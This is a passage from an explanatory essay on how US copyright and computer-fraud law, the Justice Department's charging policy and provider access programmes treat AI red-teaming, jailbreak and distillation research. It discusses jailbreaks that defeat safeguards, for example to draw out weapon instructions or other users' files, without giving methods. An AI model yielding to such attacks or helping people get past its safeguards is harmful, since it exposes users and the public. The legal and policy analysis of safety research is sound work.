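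Researchers can't rely completely on the Copyright Office's decision, because it doesn't bind courts. The Office thought, on what it called a thin record, that rotating IP addresses was probably not circumvention, but in 2026 Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted in Google's case against SerpApi that it could be. The Office's reasoning about jailbreaks depends on how a prompt works, not why someone wrote it. If courts follow that reasoning, section 1201 will be of little use against anyone who jailbreaks a model, whether for research or to evade a usage policy.

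Petitions for the next round were due on August 24, 2026, and the first comments on ten proposed classes are due on December 7, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). Opponents' comments are due by February 22, 2027, and replies a month later. Any new exemption would probably take effect in October 2027. To succeed where Weiss failed, supporters of AI research would need evidence that section 1201 itself had stopped someone, such as a threatening letter or a cancelled study.

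### The Justice Department's policy

In its 2022 policy on CFAA charges, the Justice Department also tells federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The department defines this as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results primarily to promote security or safety.

Some AI testing clearly fits this definition. A researcher who checks whether a chatbot can be tricked into revealing another customer's files is looking for a security flaw. A jailbreak that produces instructions for a weapon might also qualify, because it defeats a safeguard. Research on racial bias is much harder to fit. NTIA suggested that biased output could count as a security flaw under similar wording in the existing section 1201 exemption for security research, but the Copyright Office declined to adopt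 that reading. The Justice Department wrote to the Office in April 2024 to stress the value of AI safety research, which suggests it has little wish to prosecute such work.

The Justice Department's charging policy does not stop a company from suing, and the department can change it. After *Van Buren*, a researcher who only breaches a contract while their account is open faces little risk under the CFAA, but continuing after a suspension or ban can create a serious one. In the Copyright Office's view, Southen's extra accounts did not amount to circumvention, but if Midjourney had told him in writing never to return, it could have cited *Facebook v. Power Ventures* to support a CFAA claim.

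### Telling researchers from bad actors

Providers can reply that a broad exemption would also protect the people they most want to stop. A distiller could call its campaign an evaluation, and someone evading a filter could claim to be testing it. The Copyright Office would have had "significant reservations" about an exemption for using servers without a right of access, because answering large numbers of prompts is expensive and could make free services harder to offer.

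Longpre and colleagues would mostly judge people by what they did. Someone who made sexual images of his neighbour, reported nothing to the provider and kept the pictures would have trouble passing as a researcher. This approach protects people without credentials, and providers don't need to approve every project. But the judgement comes only after the event, which is too late if someone has used the model to learn how to make a nerve agent.

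A provider can instead approve researchers in advance, as it does for many bounties. It then knows who is testing the model, but it also chooses its own critics. Longpre and colleagues reported a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to get into its access programmes. They proposed letting universities and non-profit organisations vet researchers. Each organisation would have its own API keys and take responsibility for any misuse. Meta has used the University of Michigan in a similar role for research on its social media data. An artist like Southen, who has no university backing, might still be left out.

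Providers could combine rules about conduct with checks on who researchers are. Conduct rules seem sufficient for research on bias or plagiarism, where mistakenly protecting a bad actor does limited harm. Tests involving weapons or serious hacking justify checking researchers first, and ideally giving those who are verified a separate service. The separate service would also give the provider a stronger CFAA claim against intruders.

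Distillation research needs different conditions, since its prompts are mostly harmless. A provider could let researchers train small models if they registered the project, stayed under a limit on total outputs and did not sell the result. A limit of 100,000 would allow Jahan and Sun's 48,000 questions but exclude MiniMax's alleged 13 million exchanges. A lab could still divide its work among many supposed research projects, so the provider would need to verify the institution behind each one.
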